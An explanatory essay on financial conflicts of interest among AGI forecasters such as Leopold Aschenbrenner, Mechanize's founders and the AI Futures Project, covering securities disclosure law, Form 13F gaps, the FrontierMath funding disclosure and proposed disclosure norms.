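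Aschenbrenner was right about spending but expected the revenue too soon. The investing site Stock Alarm puts the capital spending of the big cloud companies above $600 billion a year. Not all of that is for AI, but the figure also leaves out many other companies building data centres. Aschenbrenner had expected a company like Google or Microsoft to be earning AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and thought this would persuade investors to pay for much larger clusters. AI shares fell sharply in July because investors doubted whether revenue would justify the spending.

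Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI is harder to score. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he expected the effective computing power behind the best models to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. He also predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best score was then about 60%. Dubach lists a score of 94% by May 2026. But Aschenbrenner defined AGI as AI that can do an AI researcher's job, which is not the same as answering exam questions, and he warned that a shortage of training data might stop progress. He called AGI by 2027 plausible, so the forecast would not be proved wrong if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of that year.

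The forecast of a government project has the least evidence behind it so far. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. As of May 2026, Dubach had found neither the merger nor the funding. The closest developments were defence contracts, including one worth $200 million for Anthropic, and the Genesis Mission, a 2025 executive order that set government laboratories to work on AI for science. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the project might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. A few larger contracts could meet that loose standard, so the merger and the funding are better tests of his forecast.

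The overall verdict depends on which forecasts a reviewer counts. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a passage in which Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker* lists four predictions and concludes that all of them have come true. Witt's list covers spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying, struggling software companies, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs, but it does not include the government project.

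### How Aschenbrenner's statements changed

At the end of his chapter on computing clusters, Aschenbrenner invited readers to work out what the chapter meant for shares in Nvidia and TSMC, hinting that "it's still not even close to fully priced in." He added that people with situational awareness had "bought much lower than you". This suggests that he or people he knew already owned the shares, but he didn't say so.

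By September 2025 Aschenbrenner's fund held put options on both companies, and the hint is still in the online essay. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that his latest letter to investors predicts Nvidia will lose its "moat", its protection from competitors. There are innocent explanations for the puts, since Nvidia's price had risen a great deal since 2024 and they may have been insurance against a fall. Even so, someone who read the essay in the autumn of 2025 and bought Nvidia was following a hint that its author may no longer have believed. This is the closest thing in his public record to the selective silence that critics feared.

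He has also moved his forecast closer. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and in the November 2026 letter he forecasts it for 2028. The earlier date is convenient for a manager with about half his fund's assets in Anthropic, especially when he has just reported a 65% quarterly loss and may soon want new money.

However, Kokotajlo has no fund, and in April 2026 he also brought his median date for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year. If the same evidence persuaded both men, Aschenbrenner's financial stake may explain little or none of his revision. The comparison is rough, because the two were forecasting different milestones and Kokotajlo may still own OpenAI equity.

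Aschenbrenner has changed his mind more obviously about investing. In remarks that Varun quotes, he now says that his firm had an "arrogant West Coast attitude" towards East Coast investors with different views of AI, and that "the market humbled us". But he hasn't become less confident about AI, which is reasonable because the July losses provided little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Why the Mechanize founders have long timelines

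The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, have expected AGI later than many of their critics have, and they did so before they started the company. Their example suggests that having a stake in AI doesn't simply make people expect AGI sooner.

In 2022, three years before the launch of Mechanize, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. Around the time of the launch, one founder put AGI 30 to 40 years away, according to a commenter on Leong's post, and Besiroglu and Erdil defended late dates for AGI on Patel's podcast. After Mechanize began to focus on software engineering, Barnett still thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely. None of these statements suggests that founding a company made the founders expect AGI sooner.

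Losing their bet did not necessarily give Barnett and Besiroglu a reason to shorten their timelines, because at least some of the bet's milestones were test scores. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will pass exams and still believe that automating most jobs will take decades.

For its estimate of how fast algorithms improve, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites a 2022 study by Mechanize founders Erdil and Besiroglu, who found that the computing power needed to reach a given score at recognizing images fell about threefold each year. Aschenbrenner combined this trend with others and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible, while at least one Mechanize founder expected it decades later. The evidence was consistent with both forecasts, and each forecast suited the forecaster's business.

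A long timeline to AGI can benefit Mechanize because the company sells training environments to labs that are still trying to automate work. Suppose it earns $50 million a year in profit until AGI arrives, after which nobody needs its product. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay about $124 million for those profits if AGI is three years away, and $471 million if it is 30 years away.

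But labs that expect AGI soon might also spend more on training. If this raised the company's profit to $200 million a year, three years of profit would be worth about $497 million, slightly more than 30 years at the lower rate. Either forecast could therefore raise the value of the founders' equity, depending on how the labs respond.

The founders' work is also easier to defend if AGI is far off. One of Barnett's critics conceded that if timelines were long enough, there might be an argument for speeding up AI so that AGI arrives before biotechnology causes a catastrophe.

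The date the founders predict is no evidence of bias by itself, because critics could find a financial motive for any date. They can say that the founders predict AGI for the 2050s to reassure the public and keep their customers, but they could also have said that a prediction of 2027 was meant to excite investors. The bet is better evidence, because Barnett and Besiroglu offered it long before they had a company to promote. It suggests that they already held their opinions and chose a business that fitted them.

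### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario in which AI companies build a superintelligence with dangerous goals by the end of 2027. In November, he wrote on X that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030". He moved his dates earlier in the April 2026 update, and a further update that year added new forecasting methods.

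The AI Futures Project is funded by donations and grants, and it could probably raise more by sounding alarmed, but that incentive was much the same throughout this period. Jaan Tallinn's offer to match donations, for example, was open both in November, when Kokotajlo gave the later date, and in April, when he gave the earlier one. A desire to alarm donors would have favoured an early date both times. The November revision was also awkward for the group because its best-known work has 2027 in its title.

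A constant incentive could still make every forecast date too early by a similar amount, and the forecasters' revisions would not reveal this. Comparing the forecasts with events is a better check. In Todd's comparison, *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was more accurate than most forecasts by people with less reason to sound alarmed.

### Would their own advice cost them money?

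Holdings can also help readers judge policy advice. Greed is a bad explanation for advice that would make the adviser poorer. Readers learn much less when the advice would make the adviser richer, because the adviser may still be sincere.

| Advice | Who would be affected | Likely effect on their holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Strict security at AI labs | Aschenbrenner's fund in 2024 and 2025 | Little change, perhaps a gain |
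| Strict security at AI labs | The fund now, with about half its assets in Anthropic | Loss |
| A government AGI project | The fund in 2024 and 2025 | Large gain |
| A government AGI project | The fund now | Depends on the terms |
| More gas power and faster permits | The fund in 2024 and 2025 | Gains and losses |
| A delay of superintelligence until 2040 | Macroscopic Ventures, and Kokotajlo if he kept his OpenAI equity | Loss |
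| No slowdown | Founders of Mechanize | Gain |

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner recommended government vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, and data centres isolated from outside networks for both training and running the most advanced models. He thought it worth accepting a 10% slowdown at American labs to stop China stealing their work. The actual slowdown could be greater. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers waiting for approval to run experiments and giving up some altogether.

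When the fund mainly owned suppliers of power and equipment, companies it didn't own would have borne most of this cost. Builders of secure data centres might have gained. Today, following the same advice would slow Anthropic's research, and Anthropic would struggle to sell access to a model that ran on isolated computers. A rule that applied to every lab would hurt Anthropic less than acting alone, because its competitors would slow down too.

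Aschenbrenner presented his main claim about the government project as a prediction, calling it "not normative, but descriptive". But he also wrote that it would be better for the project to start early and that no other option was sane, so it is fair to treat the claim as advice too. Trillions of dollars of public spending on chips and power would have greatly benefited the fund's early holdings. The effect on Anthropic's shareholders is less clear. If a merger of the labs paid them half of what their shares were worth, a $5 billion stake would lose $2.5 billion, about a quarter of the fund's assets.

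People can support a government AGI project without owning an investment fund. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that without state help, companies may be unable to stop determined governments from stealing their models. It also cites a US congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's advice was therefore within the range of ordinary national-security opinion. If he keeps recommending a government takeover while half of his fund is in Anthropic, that will be better evidence of his sincerity than the original essay.

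Aschenbrenner's energy advice looks the most self-serving, but it would have helped some of his fund's holdings and hurt others. While the fund was buying electricity companies, he wanted the government to waive environmental reviews and let data centres burn more natural gas. Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner's advocacy could help many of his trades. The energy advice would have helped equipment makers and data-centre builders. But faster permits would also have brought more competition to owners of existing power plants, who profit from scarcity, and to the bitcoin miners, which were valuable largely because they already had grid connections.

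Money from AI shares is a poor explanation for the AI Futures Project's advice to delay superintelligence until 2040. The delay would probably reduce the value of AI companies, even though they would save money on training, because investors have priced in years of rapid growth. Macroscopic Ventures would lose money if it still owns its Anthropic shares, and so would Kokotajlo if he kept his OpenAI equity. Influence and future grants could still motivate the group, since governments that adopted the plan would probably want its help.

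Barnett's advice, by contrast, favors Mechanize's business. If labs and governments accept his case for faster AI, the labs keep buying training environments. If they slow AI down instead, training budgets would be among the first things cut. Besiroglu, who moved to Google DeepMind, has a similar interest in continued progress. Barnett's argument may still be right, but readers can't treat it as an admission against his financial interest, as they might if he called for a pause.

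Governments take years to act on advice, and investors can change their holdings in the meantime. This weakens the test for everyone in the table except the founders of a private company, who can't easily sell. In less than two years, Aschenbrenner's fund went from mainly owning suppliers of power and equipment to having about half its assets in Anthropic.

### Why the evidence is weak

These comparisons involve only three groups, and they attracted attention partly because they were controversial. Even if all three groups had moved their dates earlier, the evidence would have been weak, because that would happen one time in eight if stakes had no effect and each group was equally likely to move its dates earlier or later.

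The direction of cause is also unclear. People who expect AGI soon buy AI shares for that reason, so we would expect shareholders to have shorter timelines even if owning shares did not influence anyone's views. Aschenbrenner had similar views at OpenAI before he opened his fund. He wrote in his 2024 essay that he had once been more sceptical of short timelines, but he published no comparably detailed forecast from that period. We can't know whether he would have written a different essay if he had planned a different career.

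A good record doesn't rule out bias either. Suppose a forecaster would have predicted AGI in 2031, but a stake in AI shifts the estimate to 2028. If AGI then arrives in 2028, the bias will look like skill. Most forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years, so anyone with a reason to lean towards early dates has tended to score well.

A period of disappointing progress would be more revealing. In late 2025, Kokotajlo said that AI seemed to be falling behind his scenario and moved his forecast later. If progress slows again, readers can see whether Aschenbrenner does the same, and whether he tells the public as soon as he tells his investors.

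## Disclosure rules and the norms proposed for AI forecasters

American law gives Aschenbrenner's investors some protection against misleading statements, but his readers much less. In November 2026 he sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages with his latest forecast of superintelligence. The public could read it only because a stock analyst posted it online, according to Dina.

Most of the binding disclosure rules protect people who buy and sell securities (shares, bonds and similar investments). They apply to someone who recommends a security, manages other people's money or holds a large position. Forecasting AGI does not by itself bring someone under these rules, so a forecaster can have a large stake in AI and no legal duty to mention it.

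### Advisers who trade on their own advice

In 1960 Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November, the firm bought a company's shares and then recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment. Each time the price rose within days, and the firm sold its own shares at a profit. It didn't tell subscribers about these trades. People in the industry call this scalping.

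The leading case on the subject is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked for a court order that would make the firm disclose such trades. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that anyone had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed those decisions, holding that under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, courts could order disclosure without proof of either.

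The firm had argued that its advice was honest, but the justices thought this made no difference. An adviser who trades this way has a reason to pick shares that will jump when subscribers read about them, instead of shares that will do well for years. The adviser may do this without realizing it. In the study that led to the Act, one prominent adviser said that he would put the emphasis on subconscious motives. American law has therefore treated unconscious bias as a reason for disclosure for more than 60 years.

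The order the SEC wanted covered the firm's dealings in a recommended security shortly before and after the recommendation, including short sales and options, but not everything the firm owned. Under an order like this, a fund manager would have to reveal that they had bought a recommended share last week and planned to sell it soon, but not that most of their wealth depended on AI.

The adviser also owes this duty only to clients. In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), an appeals court decided that a hedge fund manager's client is the fund, not its investors. The SEC responded with Rule 206(4)-8, which forbids advisers to mislead a fund's investors or anyone they are inviting to invest. Aschenbrenner's July 2026 letter inviting investors to add money falls under that rule, though this doesn't mean he broke it.

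Registered advisers must also have written procedures to prevent misuse of inside information, and their staff must report personal trades to the firm. The fund hired a new chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe, in 2026. She may well have rules for handling Aschenbrenner's family tie to Anthropic, but the law doesn't require her to publish them.

People who read *Situational Awareness* online are neither clients nor investors, so Aschenbrenner has no duty under these rules to tell them when he changes his mind.

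### Publishers and bloggers

Christopher Lowe lost his right to work as an investment adviser in 1981, after convictions that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Advisers Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The majority concluded that Congress meant the Act to cover advice tailored to a client's needs, not opinions that anyone could buy.

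The decision may not protect a blogger who promotes shares they own. There was no evidence that Lowe had traded in anything he wrote about, and the justices called his newsletters "completely disinterested". They distinguished genuine publications from promotional material, and regular publications from bulletins issued in response to market events. An investor who publishes an occasional essay praising data-centre companies, each time after buying their shares, might therefore fall outside the exclusion, although the justices did not have to decide such a case.

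Even an exempt publisher may not defraud readers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that scalping is most dangerous in a publication with a large circulation. It added that the SEC and prosecutors could still use the mail fraud law and Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud. The SEC later sued Yun Soo Oh Park, an internet stock picker known as Tokyo Joe, accusing him of taking secret payment to promote a company's shares and lying about his own trades. Park argued that he was not an investment adviser because he gave no personalized advice. The judge let the case go ahead, and Park settled.

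These cases matter little to most AGI forecasters, because they don't recommend shares. Someone who owns $200,000 of Nvidia shares and predicts on a blog that AGI will arrive by 2029 would not normally break any American rule by not disclosing the shares.

### Bank analysts and European recommendations

Analysts at brokerage firms and investment banks have to disclose much more under Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. A research report must disclose any financial interest that the analyst or a member of the analyst's household has in the company it covers, and the nature of that interest. The firm must disclose its own holding if it owns at least 1% of the company's shares. Analysts generally may not trade against their own latest recommendation, or buy shares in a company in an industry they cover before it lists on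 the stock market.

If these rules had applied to Aschenbrenner, he could not have invested as he did. A bank analyst who had recommended Nvidia and TSMC, as Aschenbrenner's essay came close to doing, would normally have had to change the recommendation before buying put options on them. An analyst who covered AI companies could not have bought Anthropic shares before the listing. Aschenbrenner could do both because he runs a hedge fund, not a brokerage firm. Rule 2241 also excludes general commentary on the economy and the markets, and a regulator would probably classify most AGI timelines that way.

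The European Union's rules cover more people. Article 20 of its Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. It covers bloggers as well as banks and can apply to an author in San Francisco if the shares trade on a European market, as Nvidia's do. More detailed standards require professionals, and others who present themselves as financial experts, to disclose a net long or short position above 0.5% of a company's shares.

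An implied proposal counts as a recommendation if the author is an independent analyst or someone whose main business is producing recommendations. For anyone else, only a direct proposal of a particular investment decision counts. Aschenbrenner's hint about Nvidia and TSMC might meet the first test but would probably fail the second.

Article 12 of the same regulation more directly addresses the concern about forecasters who buy and then publish. It treats someone as a market manipulator if they take a position in a security, voice an opinion about it in the media, and profit from the effect on its price without having disclosed the conflict of interest when they voiced the opinion. Unlike the American rule on scalping by advisers, it doesn't require the victims to be clients.

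These rules require little of startup founders. Mechanize's shares aren't publicly traded, and its founders' essays on automation don't recommend investments. If the founders sold shares, fraud law would cover what they told the buyer, but it wouldn't require them to mention their equity whenever they argued for faster AI.

| Rule | Fund manager | Startup founder | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Advisers Act | Yes, for the fund and its investors | No | Usually exempt as a publisher |
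| Form 13F | Yes, from $100 million of reportable securities | No | No, if investing only their own money |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | No, unless at a brokerage firm | No | No |
| Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation | Only when recommending securities traded in the EU | Only when recommending securities traded in the EU | Only when recommending securities traded in the EU |
| Rule 10b-5 | Fraud only | Fraud only | Fraud only |

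### What the fund's filings left out

Managers must file Form 13F if they control at least $100 million of reportable securities on the last trading day of any month, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). People who invest only their own money never have to file. The AI shares that Joe Carlsmith mentioned when he joined Anthropic would not appear on a Form 13F whatever they were worth.

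A fund has 45 days after each quarter to file, so it can keep shares bought on 1 July secret until the middle of November. If it sells them before the end of September, it never has to report them. New funds can wait more than a year. If a fund first passes $100 million at the end of January, its first report is for December and is due the following February. A manager partway through a large programme of buying or selling can also ask the SEC to keep particular positions confidential for up to a year at first.

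The form omits stakes in private companies, shares that trade only abroad, short positions, options that the fund has sold to others, cash and debts. Managers are also not supposed to subtract a short position from a long one. A fund that owned $100 million of Micron shares and had sold short $150 million would report $100 million, even though it would make money if Micron fell.

A filing can therefore give a badly distorted picture of a fund like Aschenbrenner's. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) listed the Korean memory maker SK Hynix among the fund's public investments. Form 13F doesn't cover shares bought on the Korean exchange, so readers of the filings could not have known about them. The filings also didn't show how much the fund had borrowed. Citadel bought only the debt-financed part of the listed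 portfolio, and nobody could have identified that part from a Form 13F.

The filing for the end of September 2026 was even less informative. The fund's reported holdings fell from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion in three months, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). The fund still had about $10 billion, roughly half of it in Anthropic, but someone who saw only the reported figures might have thought that Aschenbrenner had almost stopped investing in AI.

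About $1 billion of the reported $1.58 billion was the value of shares on which the fund held call options. The other $600 million or so was shares the fund owned, which made up around 6% of its assets. The form doesn't show when the options expire or the price at which they let the fund buy shares.

The Anthropic stake was the largest omission. In August, Dina (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Situational Awareness had sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount. But according to BigGo Finance, the fund still held Anthropic shares in November, so it may have sold only part of the stake. Outsiders couldn't check this in a filing because Anthropic was still private at the end of September. If the fund still owns the shares at the end of December, they should appear in its next filing, due by 16 February 2027.

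Investors with more than 5% of a listed company must report their stake separately. Situational Awareness's purchase of Nebius shares became public this way in May 2026, about three months before the fund would have had to list it on Form 13F.

Regulators get information that the public doesn't through Form PF, a confidential report that many private fund advisers file on matters such as borrowing. In 2026 the SEC and the agency that regulates derivatives proposed to narrow the form's requirements, according to the law firm Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*. The SEC says only advisers with at least $1 billion in private funds would have to file, up from $150 million. The threshold for large hedge fund advisers, who report in more detail, would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner's fund is close to the proposed $10 billion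 threshold after its losses in July, so if its assets fall further, the change could leave regulators with less information about it too.

### Voluntary codes

Economists faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics found that some academics had written about financial regulation without mentioning their paid work for financial firms. In 2012 the American Economic Association adopted a disclosure policy for its journals. Authors must name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years and list any relevant position as an officer or board member. They must disclose the same information about close relatives and partners, and say whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before publication.

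The association counts a party as interested if it has a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject, so a campaign group could qualify as well as a bank. It urges economists to follow the same principles in newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony, but it can enforce them only in its own journals.

The policy suits grants and consulting fees better than shares. A forecaster who bought $1 million of Nvidia shares on the stock market has received almost no money from Nvidia itself. The AI Futures Project would have more to disclose, because its forecasters would probably have to name any of its anonymous private donors who have a stake in the subject under the association's approach.

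Most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code lets them own shares but bars them from taking part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. They must declare any holdings that they could benefit through their job, including those of close family as far as they know, and sell them if told to. These declarations go to the employer, so readers of the institute's reports don't see them.

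METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. This policy protects METR's income from the companies' influence, but it doesn't show what METR's employees own. Epoch's published rules about partners cover clients and sponsors, and they don't show what its employees own either.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A trustee who wants to slow down a profitable product therefore doesn't risk losing money on directly held shares. But the rule may still let trustees own shares through an investment fund, or work for a charity that expects donations from Anthropic's employees.

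### The late disclosure of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch released its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, who would launch Mechanize three months later, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to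 many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on them, and Epoch was keeping some problems back to test models on questions OpenAI had not seen.

OpenAI was therefore Epoch's client, the owner of much of the test, and one of the companies whose models were tested on it. These roles do not show that o3's score was false. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had used a different version, more computing power and a different selection of problems in December 2024.

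The mathematicians had the best reason to complain, because any who would have refused to help OpenAI had already handed over their work. Readers who learned of OpenAI's involvement in December could still reinterpret the score.

The American Economic Association requires authors who have agreed not to name a funder to say at least that the agreement exists. Epoch could have done this in November 2024 without breaking its contract, and contributors and readers would have known to ask who was paying.

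### Norms proposed for forecasters

The simplest norm would be for forecasters to state their interests beside every forecast. This is an inference from the economists' policy, which was not designed for AI, but some forecasters already do something similar. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post about a possible crash in AI shares, Benjamin Todd mentioned that about half of his shareholdings were in AI companies, especially chip makers. That is useful background to his 2026 comparison of forecasts, though he may have sold the shares since.

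Writing a disclosure statement takes a forecaster a few minutes and means giving up some privacy. The main objection is that disclosure can make biased advice worse, as it did in the experiments with the jar of coins.

**Recusal.** British civil servants step back from decisions that affect their investments, and a forecasting group could adapt the idea. Members with AI shares could collect data and build models, while someone who owns none sets the published date for AGI. This too is an inference, and no commentator has proposed it for AI forecasters. The group would lose some of its members' judgement, which could be serious if the group is small.

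Suppose four forecasters each predict a date for AGI, and each is typically wrong by about four years, with independent errors. The average of their dates would be wrong by about two years. If three of them owned AI shares and this made their dates one year too early, the average would be wrong by about 2.1 years. If those three recused themselves, the remaining forecaster would be wrong by about four years. Recusal would make the group more accurate only if the bias was larger than about 4.6 years. In practice, forecasters read each other's work and make some of the same mistakes, so averaging helps less and recusal would improve accuracy at a smaller bias.

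A commenter on Todd's post urged AI safety donors to sell all their AI shares. The commenter compared them to climate donors who invest in oil companies, and suspected that some would support a pause in AI development only after selling. The commenter's own wealth was mostly in cryptocurrency and startups, so following this advice would probably have cost them little.

Todd worried about bias too, but thought selling could be extremely expensive. He imagined AI companies growing from 5% to 50% of the stock market while other companies kept the same value. In that case, $1,000 of AI shares would become $19,000, $1,000 in an index fund would become $1,900, and $1,000 in other companies would stay the same. An investor who moved from AI shares to the index would end up with 90% less, and one who avoided AI entirely would end up with about 95% less. Most of that lost money might have gone to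 charity. These figures assume that AI transforms the economy and that its profits go to companies whose shares the investor could have bought.

A commenter named Adam told Carlsmith that people who influence a lab's risk assessments should ideally give up their AI shares, though he recognized this would be difficult when AI made up so much of the market. Carlsmith pointed out that equity is a large part of pay at AI companies. If only safety researchers gave it up, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable. A lab could avoid this by paying them the same total in cash, an option Carlsmith discussed.

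**Index funds only.** The commenter who wanted donors to divest made an exception for funds that track the whole stock market, since avoiding every AI company would be impractical. Another participant objected that such funds were far from neutral, because a few large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, already made up about 30% of the S&P 500.

This objection also changes the cost. If no companies join or leave the index, then:

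growth of AI shares ÷ growth of the index = AI's final share of the index ÷ its starting share

In Todd's example, AI grows from 5% to 50% of the market, a ratio of 10, and someone who holds the index instead of AI shares gives up 90% of the final sum. If AI starts at 30%, the ratio is about 1.7 and they give up 40%. So the more of the market AI already takes up, the less money someone gives up by following the rule, and the less the rule reduces the conflict.

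The participant who criticized index funds suggested that someone who wanted to be truly neutral might even bet against AI companies, to offset other ways they would gain from AI. A large bet against these companies would instead give a forecaster a reason to predict that AI progress will stall.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to hold AI shares in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The commenter who favoured divestment replied that people would still want the shares to rise, because they would also love to give away a billion dollars.

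Putting shares in such a fund is also hard to reverse, and charities of this kind can't pay for election campaigns. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity wondered whether the pledge had been a mistake, because political donations might have done more good.

After Mechanize launched, Leong argued that forecasting institutes might restrict how employees use what they learn, as some other professions do. Leong thought that applicants who planned to use their knowledge of AI to start a company were entitled to say so, but that the institute didn't have to hire them. An institute with such a rule could lose good applicants, and its employees could have less freedom to choose their next job.

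The main objection in the replies was that nobody could enforce the proposed norm, since an outsider could seldom trace a product back to something its inventor learned at an institute. Courts in California, where Mechanize is based, generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop former employees from competing.

A narrower rule might work better, though this is an inference from the discussion, not Leong's proposal. An institute could forbid staff to use unpublished data and confidential conversations. It could also require anyone planning an AI company to say so at once and stop working on evaluations of its likely customers. Under this rule, Epoch's partners would have known what to expect while Besiroglu and Erdil were still working there after Mechanize's launch.

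### A sample disclosure

A useful disclosure statement would combine parts of these rules. The example below is for Joan Pettersen, an invented forecaster with a net worth of $3 million, who has just published a median forecast of 2031 for AGI. It mentions Halden, an invented AI lab.

> Joan Pettersen owns about $600,000 of Nvidia shares, which she can sell at any time, and about $900,000 of shares in Halden, a private AI lab, valued at the price of its last funding round. She cannot sell the Halden shares before 1 June 2028. The two holdings make up half of her net worth. She has no short positions or options. Her husband works in sales at Halden and owns another $300,000 of its shares, with the same restriction. About a third of her employer's budget comes from a donor who also owns Halden shares. She last traded AI shares on 3 September 2026, and will not trade any for 30 days after publishing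 this forecast. Nobody at Halden saw the forecast before publication.

The details about her husband and the direction of her holdings follow FINRA's rule for analysts, and the sentence about review before publication follows the economists' policy. The promise not to trade goes further than the order in the *Capital Gains* case, which would have required the firm only to disclose its trades. None of the rules for analysts or economists requires the earliest sale date, but readers need it to see how she could profit. She could sell her Nvidia shares in a month and profit if the forecast had helped to raise their price. She can gain from the Halden shares only if their price holds up until June 2028, when readers will know more about whether 2031 was a sensible date.

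Readers can also work out that if both companies' shares fell by 20%, she would lose $300,000, or a tenth of her net worth, and her husband would lose $60,000.

The statement would still be incomplete. The Halden figure is an estimate, because private companies have no public market price. Readers would not know whether Halden had offered her a job, what her husband tells her about its unreleased models, or whether she had withheld an analysis that pointed to 2040. They would also have to trust her, since nobody audits a blogger's finances. The statement also covers only a single day. If Halden let its shareholders sell early, as private companies sometimes do, Pettersen could cash in $900,000 before 2028 while the page still gave the old date.
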